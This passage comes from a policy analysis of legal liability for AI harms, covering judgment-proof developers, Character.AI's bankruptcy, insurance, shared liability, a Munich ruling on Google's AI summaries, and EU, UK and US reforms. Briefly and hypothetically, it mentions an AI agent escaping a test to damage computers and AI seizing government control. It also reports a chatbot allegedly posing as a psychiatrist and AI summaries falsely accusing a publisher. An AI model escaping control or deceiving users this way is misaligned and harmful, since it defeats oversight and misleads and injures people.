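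In Shavell's model, a firm that spends x on care causes harm h with probability p(x). If its assets y are smaller than h, it minimises x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)h, because it can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $100 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $500 million of expected harm but reduce the developer's expected liability by only $25 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it. If the possible harm were $2 trillion, the safeguard would prevent twice as much expected harm but still save the developer only $25 million.

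Negligence gives developers somewhat more reason to take precautions than strict liability does. A strictly liable developer would still refuse a $40 million safeguard, because it would save the developer only $25 million. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing, so the developer would save the full $50 million by buying the safeguard and would do so. If the safeguard cost $100 million, the developer would refuse it under either rule. Shavell also found that judgment-proof firms take on too much risky activity and have little reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses that otherwise fall on victims.

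Losses on this scale have happened without AI. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The largest developers are valued at far more than $50 billion, but those valuations mostly reflect expected future profits. A catastrophe could wipe out those expectations just as victims sued, and shareholders would not have to cover damages the firm could not pay.

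### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A company can also be unable to pay for much smaller harms. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times. On 12 October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. Mint reported that the company estimated its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each.

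Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle in January to settle five of the families' lawsuits. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, says that court papers showed those settlements were neither final nor paid, and that nobody has disclosed the sums. Kentucky and Pennsylvania had also sued, Pennsylvania over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. At the first bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer for 40 state attorneys general said the states were negotiating a settlement, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*.

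Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that, in a court filing, the company blamed its bankruptcy on high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The available figures suggest that costs mattered more. According to a declaration from the chief executive, which Bot Mutiny cites from the news site 404 Media, the company spent $56.1 million on computing power and $19.7 million on staff in the first eight months of 2026. That is about $9.5 million a month, while revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Character.AI would have been losing money even if nobody had sued, although the lawsuits may have made it harder to find new investors.

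Poor profits were therefore the main threat to Character.AI's survival. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, firms in this situation take too little care. A company that may run out of cash within a year has little financial reason to worry about a court judgment that might come in three years.

Bankruptcy generally halts lawsuits against the company and turns the people suing it into creditors. Lenders with collateral are usually paid first, followed by legal fees and other costs of the bankruptcy. People with injury claims then share what remains with the other unsecured creditors. The families can still pursue Google, which is not bankrupt.

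Character.AI is selling its assets in two parts. Disney bid $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims it holds. A firm called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of that bid is cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Together, the two bids are worth about 5% of the company's 2023 valuation.

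The $44.7 million in cash would cover between 45% and 89% of what the company estimates it owes, before bankruptcy costs. Creditors could recover less than that, because the estimate may not include the full value of injury claims that the company disputes, or more if insurers contribute.

Character.AI asked the court to let it sell the assets "free and clear" of all claims, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Bankruptcy courts often allow this because buyers pay more for a business without its old debts. If the court agreed, the new owner would run the app without being liable for earlier harm, and the families would depend on the sale money, any insurance and the other defendants for compensation. The new owner would not receive the accounts of users under 18.

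Disney hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and expects to pay them $180 million over three years, nine times the price of the technology licence, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. The company's creditors have no claim on those salaries. Much of an AI company's value can lie in what its employees know, and they can leave before victims collect anything. Character.AI's founders had already returned to Google in 2024.

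The states and the US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, objected to the rules for the sale. The judge, Brendan Shannon, indicated on 30 October that he would overrule their objections. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the company did drop a clause that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale. Realtid reports that the judge did not yet approve the releases from legal liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated.

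The court had scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December. On 3 December the attorneys general and a consumer data watchdog asked for a seven-day delay (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). The company hoped to complete both sales around the end of the month. How much the families would receive, and when, was still unknown.

### Punitive damages for warning accidents

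In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes extra punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of something much worse. For example, an AI agent might escape from a test and damage a few companies' computers, when the same flaw could have let it shut down a power grid. The developer can pay for the damaged computers but not for a blackout, so after the smaller accident the court would charge it for both the damage done and the risk of a blackout.

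In the earlier example, the developer expected to pay $50 million for $1 billion of expected harm, leaving $950 million that it did not expect to pay. Suppose the same project also has a 2% chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage. To add $950 million to the developer's expected costs, the court must award punitive damages of $950 million divided by 0.02, or $47.5 billion, which is 475 times the victim's loss. This award corrects for a disaster that the developer could not afford to pay for, unlike the damages multiplier discussed earlier, which corrects for injurers who escape liability.

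With the $100 million in compensation, the total is $47.6 billion, which the developer can barely pay. If the smaller accident had only a 1% chance of happening, the punitive award would have to be $95 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. The method works better when such warning accidents are more likely. At a 20% chance, the award would be $4.75 billion, or 47.5 times the loss.

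The court also has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Expert witnesses could easily disagree over whether it is 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, and the right punitive award would be $4.75 billion, $47.5 billion or $475 billion respectively.

US constitutional law is another obstacle. An award of 475 times the loss is far above the nine-to-one guideline in *State Farm v. Campbell*. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court struck down $2 million in punitive damages to a buyer who had lost $4,000 on a repainted car, a ratio of 500 to one.

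The Court has approved one ratio of that size. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, or 526 times as much, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the other company millions. A claimant could argue that an AI accident should also be judged by the harm it might have caused, but only the harm to that claimant would count. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that the potential harm must be harm to the claimant, and that juries may not punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the case. If an AI accident damaged a database and could also have cut off power elsewhere, the database's owner could not rely on the deaths that the power cut might have caused.

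A statute could remove the usual requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, but not the constitutional limit on their size. Legislators might do better to impose a fine payable to the state, since one victim's loss is not the natural measure of a fine. But the Constitution also forbids excessive fines, so courts would still review the amount.

Even if the award were lawful, it might improve the wrong kind of safety. Suppose the developer can buy two safeguards. Better containment costs $300 million and halves the chance of both accidents. A filter costs $20 million and halves the chance of only the smaller one. The table shows what each is worth when the court awards $47.5 billion after the smaller accident.

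| Safeguard | Cost | Saving to the developer | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment alone | $300 million | $501 million | $501 million |
| Filter alone | $20 million | $476 million | $1 million |
| Containment, if the developer already has the filter | $300 million | $263 million | $500.5 million |

Weil's award would work perfectly if containment were the only option, because the developer would save exactly what society saves. But the developer buys the filter first, and containment is then no longer worth $300 million to it. The filter reduces embarrassing accidents but leaves the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. The developer might also conceal small accidents, which would cost even less.

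Weil anticipates this problem and would set punitive damages partly by how closely the smaller accident is tied to the catastrophic risk, so that the largest awards follow accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. In the example, the court would award the $47.5 billion only if better containment would have prevented the accident, and a developer could not avoid those damages by adding a filter that dealt with other failures. The problem would remain if the filter stopped the same accidents as containment. Judges would also need to understand why a system failed, which is often hard even for the people who built it.

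Weil also accepts that his method depends on smaller cases coming to court first, which won't happen if a dangerous system behaves well until it causes a disaster. He therefore combines punitive damages with compulsory insurance, and would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities.

### Compulsory insurance

Suppose the law required full insurance and an insurer agreed to cover the entire $1 trillion. Ignoring overheads and profit, the insurer would charge $1 billion without the original $100 million safeguard and $500 million with it. The developer can afford these premiums, which it would pay before any catastrophe. It would now buy the safeguard, because doing so would cut its premium by $500 million.

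This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has the safeguard and how well it works. If it cannot, it charges every developer the same. The safeguard then saves the developer no money, so the developer has less reason to take care than an uninsured one, which has $25 million of its own to lose. Economists call this moral hazard. Shavell likewise concludes that compulsory insurance helps if insurers can observe care and can make matters worse if they cannot.

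Trout compares moral hazard with what he calls the regulatory effect of insurance, meaning everything insurers do to reduce losses. Insurance makes the world safer when the regulatory effect is larger than the moral hazard. An insurer can make the customer pay part of each loss, base the premium on the customer's own risk, inspect the customer's operations and refuse to cover firms that do not follow safety standards. It can also investigate claims and decline to pay if the customer broke the policy's terms. Insurers have also funded safety research and lobbied governments for stricter rules.

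An AI developer's insurer might demand access to test results and charge more to cover agents that can use the internet freely. It might refuse to cover a release until outside testers had tried to misuse the model. Unlike a court, it would ask for this evidence before anyone was hurt.

But Trout also describes cases in which insurers undercharged to win customers, reduced safety to ticking boxes or encouraged firms to hide information that might be used against them in court. An insurer that pays for a company's legal defence benefits when there are fewer accidents, but also when victims cannot prove their case. Trout cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who draw lessons from cybersecurity about the limits of relying on liability and insurance for AI safety.

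Trout finds that insurance can help most with catastrophes that hurt people outside the firm, where market discipline is weakest and managers tend to underestimate the danger. He thinks the frontier AI industry fits this description but doubts that useful insurance would develop without government intervention.

He therefore recommends an insurance mandate that would apply only to a few major developers and cover only catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. Ideally, one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, would cover all of these developers. Because it would have no competitors, it could refuse a bad risk without losing the customer to a less demanding insurer. It could also spread the cost of research over the whole industry.

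The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers that cover only their owner. A developer insured by its own subsidiary would have no outsider checking its work, and the money at risk would still be its own. Trout thinks a broad mandate with low limits and few restrictions would be worse. He also prefers rules that hold one party liable regardless of fault, so that insurers can concentrate on preventing accidents instead of predicting how courts will divide the blame.

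The size of the policy limits what mandatory insurance can achieve. Suppose the law requires $20 billion of cover on top of the developer's own $50 billion. Victims of the trillion-dollar accident could then collect $70 billion, and the developer and its insurer together would face 7% of the expected harm instead of 5%. The insurer would also have no financial reason to prefer an accident that just used up its policy to one ten times worse, because it would pay $20 billion either way. Its inspections might still make both accidents less likely, which is a better argument for the mandate than the extra money.

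Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, held roughly $700 billion of capital worldwide in 2025. That money also has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes, so no private market could insure a loss of $1 trillion from one AI accident. Insurers may stop covering a risk after a disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many excluded terrorism from their policies, and Congress passed a law in 2002 under which the federal government shares the losses.

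Insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no immediate plan to do so. A business that loses this cover has a stronger reason to be careful with AI agents, but the people its agents harm are less likely to receive compensation.

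Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has covered poor performance by AI products since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover for chatbot errors with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London. These policies are better suited to small errors, such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong price, than to catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a virus. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. Even $300 million is only 0.03% of a trillion-dollar loss. These sums are consistent with Anthropic's warning to investors about insurers' limited capacity.

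### Sharing the cost among rivals

The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Electricity companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the full risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a limit on liability. The government originally agreed to pay for damage above what the insurance covered, and Congress later replaced most of that commitment with payments from the industry.

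| Layer | Who pays | Current amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The private insurer of the plant where the accident happens | $500 million per site |
| Second | The operators of all US power reactors, after the accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion from 95 reactors |
| Beyond the limit | Nobody automatically; Congress decides what to do | No fixed amount |

The first two layers provide about $16.3 billion. Operators pay into the second layer only after an accident, and they can spread their payments over several years. If the accident is serious enough, they give up many of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove fault. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to 2065.

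Victims get a quicker and more certain payment, but the cap leaves a large risk with the public. Japan's government estimated in 2023 that the Fukushima accident would cost about 23 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, though this includes dismantling the plant. The US scheme would cover only a small part of that cost. Critics have long called the cap a subsidy, because operators pay neither damages nor premiums for losses above it.

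Friedman proposes a version for AI without that fixed cap. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. He models the scheme on the state guaranty associations that make US insurers pay the policyholders of a failed competitor. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

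With five developers worth $50 billion each, victims of the trillion-dollar accident could collect $250 billion instead of $50 billion. The industry as a whole would face 25% of the expected harm, but the developer that ran the project would still face only 5%, so its own reason to be careful would not change. The scheme makes that developer safer only if the other four put pressure on it.

The five firms would have some reason to cooperate, because the $100 million safeguard would halve the expected loss of each, saving each $25 million and the group $125 million. No firm would pay $100 million to save $25 million, but the five could profitably share the cost. Friedman expects developers to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and to share tools that make AI systems easier to control. He suggests an explicit exemption from competition law to reassure firms that such cooperation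 is legal. Developers might also form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest US law firms have done even though they compete for clients.

Rivals may nevertheless be poor inspectors. A developer would hesitate to open its laboratory to competitors that could copy its methods, and the competitors might call a project unsafe to delay it. An independent inspector could reduce both problems, but then the firms would not really be watching one another. A careful developer also cannot avoid its share of a careless rival's damages by taking more care itself, so it has to change what the rival does.

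The nuclear power industry is a somewhat encouraging example of firms checking each other's safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect and grade each site. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how operators came to see an accident at any plant as a threat to all of them. But they had already shared liability before 1979, at up to $5 million per reactor, and had not set up anything comparable. Fear of losing public support probably mattered more to them than shared liability. Most were also local monopolies, so they could help other plants without risking their own customers.

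Evidence from the guaranty associations is less favourable. In a 1997 study, Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith examined US insurers before and after states made them responsible for one another's failures. Insurers owned by shareholders moved into riskier investments after the change. If shared liability had led them to watch their rivals, they should have taken fewer risks. One likely reason for the result is that policyholders no longer needed to choose a safe company. This would matter less for AI accidents that injure strangers, who never chose the firm. The result therefore doesn't transfer completely, but it is still a reason to doubt that shared liability alone will make firms monitor each other.

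The formula divides the bill according to computing power and revenue, which reflect a developer's size more than its care. A large developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same share as before, while a small, reckless one would owe little. Regulators could adjust the shares for safety practices, but they would then have to judge those practices, a task Friedman hopes to shift to the firms.

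To limit moral hazard, Friedman would normally make the responsible developer spend all its own money before the others paid anything. He would allow exceptions, because letting a leading developer fail might destroy useful safety research or hand its staff and technology to a less scrupulous buyer. In such cases, the others' contributions could be treated as loans to the developer. A developer that expected to qualify for the exception would have less to fear from an accident.

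A catastrophe could also bankrupt the four developers that had done nothing wrong. Legislators would probably limit their contributions, as Congress did for reactor operators. If each of the four owed at most a tenth of its value, victims could collect $70 billion, the same as with the $20 billion insurance policy. Shared liability also depends on the ordinary law of negligence and causation, as Friedman acknowledges. If victims had only the 26% chance of winning from the earlier example, the industry's expected liability would be 6.5% of the harm, even with the full $250 billion pool.

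### When no court could award anything

Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability that AI would cause an extinction-level event. After such an event, there would be no claimants to sue, no judges to hear the case and no money to pay damages. Victims might also be unable to sue if an AI system or a small group seized control of a government and ignored its courts.

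Compulsory insurance would not make a developer pay for the risk of human extinction, because insurers set premiums according to the claims they expect, and there would be no claims after extinction. A pool of developers sharing the cost of damages would fail for the same reason. Both could still help indirectly if the precautions that prevented smaller catastrophes also made extinction less likely.

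Weil's punitive damages could in principle cover the risk of human extinction, because the developer would pay after a smaller accident, while courts still existed. But the awards would soon become too large to pay. If a court valued each of eight billion lives at $10 million, roughly what US agencies use when they weigh the costs of safety rules, the total would be $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would then be an expected harm of $80 billion, more than the developer in the example is worth. If the smaller accident had a 2% chance of happening, a court would have to award $4 trillion for the developer's expected payment to equal that harm.

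If a project could cause more harm than the firm could pay for, the law would have to stop it instead of relying on damages. A court could do so with an injunction, but someone would have to convince a judge of the danger before a disaster happened.

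## How the law changes when new harms appear

Nobody can predict every way an AI system might hurt someone, so the liability proposal depends on law that adapts. Judges can apply open standards, such as the duty to take reasonable care, to harms nobody foresaw, and legislators can rewrite the rules once they know about a harm.

In the early twentieth century, both courts and legislatures adapted American law to new harms. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court, without needing a new statute, let a motorist sue a car maker for negligence after a wheel collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with the maker. Negligence lawsuits worked badly for injured factory workers, however, and between 1911 and 1920 most states replaced those lawsuits with compensation that did not depend on fault.

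An open standard applies as soon as the harm occurs, but a firm may not know what it requires until a court rules. A statute can be more precise, but it usually helps only people who are hurt after it takes effect.

### A chatbot as a product

Product liability law developed around physical goods. When Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, Character.AI argued that its chatbot was a service rather than a product and that the First Amendment protected its output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims proceed and declined to hold that the output was protected speech, according to Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026).

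The judge let Garcia bring product claims over the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. The court could therefore apply an old rule to a new product without deciding when a publisher should be liable for dangerous ideas. The distinction may be hard to maintain, because a chatbot's design affects people mainly through what it writes.

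The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and it does not bind courts in other states. The case settled in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the chatbot was defective or an appeal court could decide whether it was a product. Marc Galanter explained in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that a company expecting many similar suits can settle the ones it is likely to lose and fight the ones it is likely to win, so the precedents tend to favour it. A settlement still costs the developer money, but it leaves the rest of the industry unsure of the law.

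The question is now before a California court. San Francisco's Superior Court is handling similar claims against OpenAI together, and they were still pending in November 2026.

### Google's AI summaries in Germany

In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, saw an AI-written summary. It began with "yes" and accused the publisher of luring customers into subscriptions and changing its name to avoid detection. The system had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies.

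The publisher and a subsidiary sent Google a warning letter on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form. On 28 May, Munich's regional court (LG München I, 2026) granted an interim injunction against most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

German courts previously protected search engines from most claims of this kind. A search engine had to act against a linked page only after someone told it about an obvious violation. The courts reasoned that people need search engines to use the internet, and that no search engine can check every page it finds.

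Google wanted host privilege to cover its AI summaries, but a Munich court refused. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons. The system had answered in its own words and made claims that appeared in none of its sources. If Google had been protected, victims would also have had nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made those claims.

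The judges added that people can search the internet without AI summaries, and that Google could compare a summary with its source pages. Google pointed out that users could check the links. The court compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which can make the publisher liable even if readers could learn the truth inside the paper.

The court reached this result without a special rule for AI. It found that the EU's AI Act left private victims' existing remedies in place and added only a right to complain to a regulator. It relied on a company's right to protect its reputation, which German law leaves judges to define case by case. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual.

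The publisher did not have to prove that Google was careless, because this kind of injunction does not depend on fault. But it received no damages, which German law normally allows only when the defendant is at fault. By the time of the judgment, Google was also showing a different summary, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

The court did not decide whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained and Google had not checked. If the duty begins only with a complaint, Google has more reason to correct errors than to prevent them. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it intended to appeal.

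### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive. It covers products that first go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules, although a substantial modification after that date may bring them under the new ones, as Mondaq explains.

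The new directive lists software as a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) says this includes cloud services and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care.

Suppose that in January 2027 a family buys an AI system that controls its heating and stores its photographs. The system learns from the family's habits and receives monthly updates. After an update in 2028, it turns off the heating during a frost. A pipe bursts, and the system deletes the photographs.

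A maker can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. That defence fails here because the defect came from an update the maker controlled. It would also fail if the maker had not supplied an update needed for safety. In deciding whether the system was defective, the court must consider the effect of the system's ability to keep learning. According to the directive's preamble, makers also remain liable for harm from products they designed to be capable of unexpected behaviour.

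The maker would still owe the family full compensation even if a hacker had helped cause the damage by exploiting a defect. It also cannot use its terms of service to limit what it owes an injured person, so the contractual caps described earlier would not reduce the family's claim.

To get evidence, the family must first present enough facts to make its claim plausible. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant documents in an understandable form, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

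The directive contains several other presumptions, all of which the maker can rebut:

- A court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- It presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.
- Once the claimant has established a defect, it presumes that the defect caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.
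- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

In the earlier example, a claimant had a 26% chance of proving negligence, so the developer skipped a $10 million safeguard that would have prevented $20 million of expected harm. Claimants under the directive do not have to prove duty or carelessness. If disclosure and the presumptions gave them an 80% chance of proving a defect and an 80% chance of proving causation, and the chance of proving loss stayed at 90%, they would have about a 58% chance of winning. The $10 million safeguard would then cut the developer's expected payments from $17.3 million to $5.8 million, so the developer would buy it. These percentages are illustrative, since courts have yet to apply the new rules.

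The presumptions help less when the evidence is statistical. In the earlier example of a training decision that caused 10 of 30 injuries, each victim could show only a one-in-three chance that the decision caused their injury, which a court might not consider likely.

Makers also have a "development risk" defence. They are not liable if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect when the product went on the market or while it remained under their control. This defence could matter most for the new harms that an adaptable law should cover. A developer could argue that nobody knew how to detect a new model's dangerous behaviour. That argument would be weaker if researchers had already described the problem and the developer had left the model unchanged.

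### Who cannot use the directive

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss of data that is never used for work. The family with the burst pipe could claim for its carpets and the cost of recovering its photographs, but a shop downstairs could not claim for its flooded stock.

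The parents of a child who died after using a chatbot could bring a product liability claim, but the Munich publisher could not, because it is a company and the damage was to its reputation. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives bad career advice from a language model as another example of harm that product liability does not cover.

The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a small model would be exempt, but a company that builds the model into a commercial product could be liable for the model's defects. A developer that gives away a model to attract customers probably would not be exempt, because the directive treats free supply as commercial if it is part of a business.

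Victims have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally expires after ten years, or 25 if a personal injury was slow to appear.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

Each of the 27 member states has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many were making no progress. By August, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had finished and eight other countries had published bills, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, which first appeared in 2025. Germany published its new act on 27 October, bringing the known total to at least four.

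A directive does not normally give people rights against private companies until their country has written it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but a victim might still have no right to disclosure or to the new presumptions. The victim could instead try to claim compensation from the government for the delay.

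The directive is meant to create the same level of protection everywhere, but it does not define terms such as "excessive difficulties" or "obvious malfunction". Mondaq reports that Sweden thought the presumptions reversed the burden of proof in practice. Countries can choose whether to allow the development-risk defence. Finland's draft left it out, while Sweden and Germany proposed to keep it.

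In Germany, disagreement over disclosure shaped the final law. At a hearing in April, the chamber of commerce, DIHK, argued that the bill covered more than EU law required and did too little to protect trade secrets (Bundestag, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet*, 2026). The consumer federation wanted victims to have access to evidence before they sued. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little need for that because he expected companies to disclose helpful evidence voluntarily to discourage hopeless claims.

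The final act includes a new expert procedure to protect trade secrets and a power to order disclosure from third parties, including software suppliers, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If a shop's chatbot injured a customer who sued only the shop, the court could still ask the developer of the underlying model for test records. The developer could refuse to reveal its trade secrets, however, and its refusal would not create a presumption that the chatbot was defective.

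### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had proposed a second directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault, which product liability does not cover. The AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could also have presumed that this fault caused the AI system's output or its failure to produce one. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

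The proposed directive could have helped people with losses outside the new product rules, such as a business that lost data or a job applicant whom an AI system unfairly rejected. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and completed the withdrawal later that year. These claimants must now rely on each country's fault rules. They may still succeed, as the Munich case shows, but a developer operating across the EU faces many different standards of proof.

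### The UK's proposal

The UK still uses product liability rules from 1987, which focus on physical goods. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, proposed extending the rules to software and AI systems, including those that customers download. The proposal would also cover design features of social media platforms.

The proposal shares much with the EU directive, including compensation for lost data and a rebuttable presumption of defect when proof is exceptionally difficult. It would create a new framework for psychiatric harm and allow claims for hidden injuries up to 25 years later. The time limit would restart if a producer substantially modified the product.

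The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. The government would then decide whether to legislate. Northern Ireland may have the new rules much sooner, since it was due to adopt the EU directive by December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*.

Until then, English courts can adapt the common law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement describes the common law as flexible enough that it may resolve new questions about AI without a precedent. Employers are automatically liable for certain wrongs by their employees, but the Taskforce does not think this rule can apply to an AI system, because the system is not a legal person.

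### Four US proposals

No comparable federal statute exists in the United States. Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 would put responsibility on different people.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers; deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system | Defective design, failure to warn, broken warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025; not enacted |
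| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents that hack | For operators, knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage; for developers, lack of reasonable safeguards against a danger they knew or had reason to know about | Announced in October 2026; not enacted |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Clearer liability for harm by agents and easier claims for third parties | Draft released on 7 October 2026 |
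| New Jersey A5607 | Anyone who creates, distributes or makes available a chatbot | Liability for any injury to a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care | In an Assembly committee in November 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act is closest to existing product liability law. Claimants could argue that the developer should have used a reasonable alternative design, but Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill also allows other design claims. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a deployer could ask to leave the case if the developer were available and solvent. That would direct claims towards the developer but let the victim pursue the deployer if the developer went bankrupt. A later draft from Senator Blackburn's office contains similar grounds for suing developers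 and deployers.

The AI Agent Accountability Act concerns only hacking. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act currently bars civil claims over negligent software design, and the bill would extend that law so that some victims could sue a developer for inadequate safeguards. MeriTalk reports that federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop hacking and attempted hacking. A court could therefore issue an injunction before anyone suffered a loss.

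The CLAIM Act, by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is less developed. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes it as draft legislation.

New Jersey's bill would impose the strictest rule but protect fewer people. Unlike the state's current product liability law, it does not expressly require a user to prove a defect. A bakery that put a chatbot on its website might have to pay if a customer followed the chatbot's advice and fell ill. The bakery could decide that the chatbot was not worth the risk, even if it was useful and rarely wrong. A hospital attacked by someone else's AI agent could not sue under the bill, because the bill protects only users. Developers might also challenge the bill under the First Amendment.

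The bill passed its first committee within two weeks of its introduction on 5 October, but neither house of the legislature had passed it by 10 November. The federal bills have less time, because any that do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

### How far AI advances while the law catches up

One way to measure the delay is to compare it with how fast AI systems improve. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic estimated that this time was doubling roughly every four months. In METR's longer series, from 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

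| Legal step | Time taken | Growth in task length, doubling every four months | Growth, doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complaint to injunction over Google's summaries | About 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Garcia's suit to the ruling on product claims | 7 months | 3.4 times | 2 times |
| Garcia's suit to the settlement | About 15 months | 13 times | 4.4 times |
| Start of the Law Commission's project to its planned report | About 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |
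| Commission's proposal for the Product Liability Directive to its application | About 50 months | 5,800 times | 140 times |

The lower figure is a safer guide for the last row, because the four-month rate describes recent progress and the Commission made its proposal in September 2022. Even at the lower figure, a model limited to one-minute tasks at the start of that process could complete tasks of more than two hours by the end.

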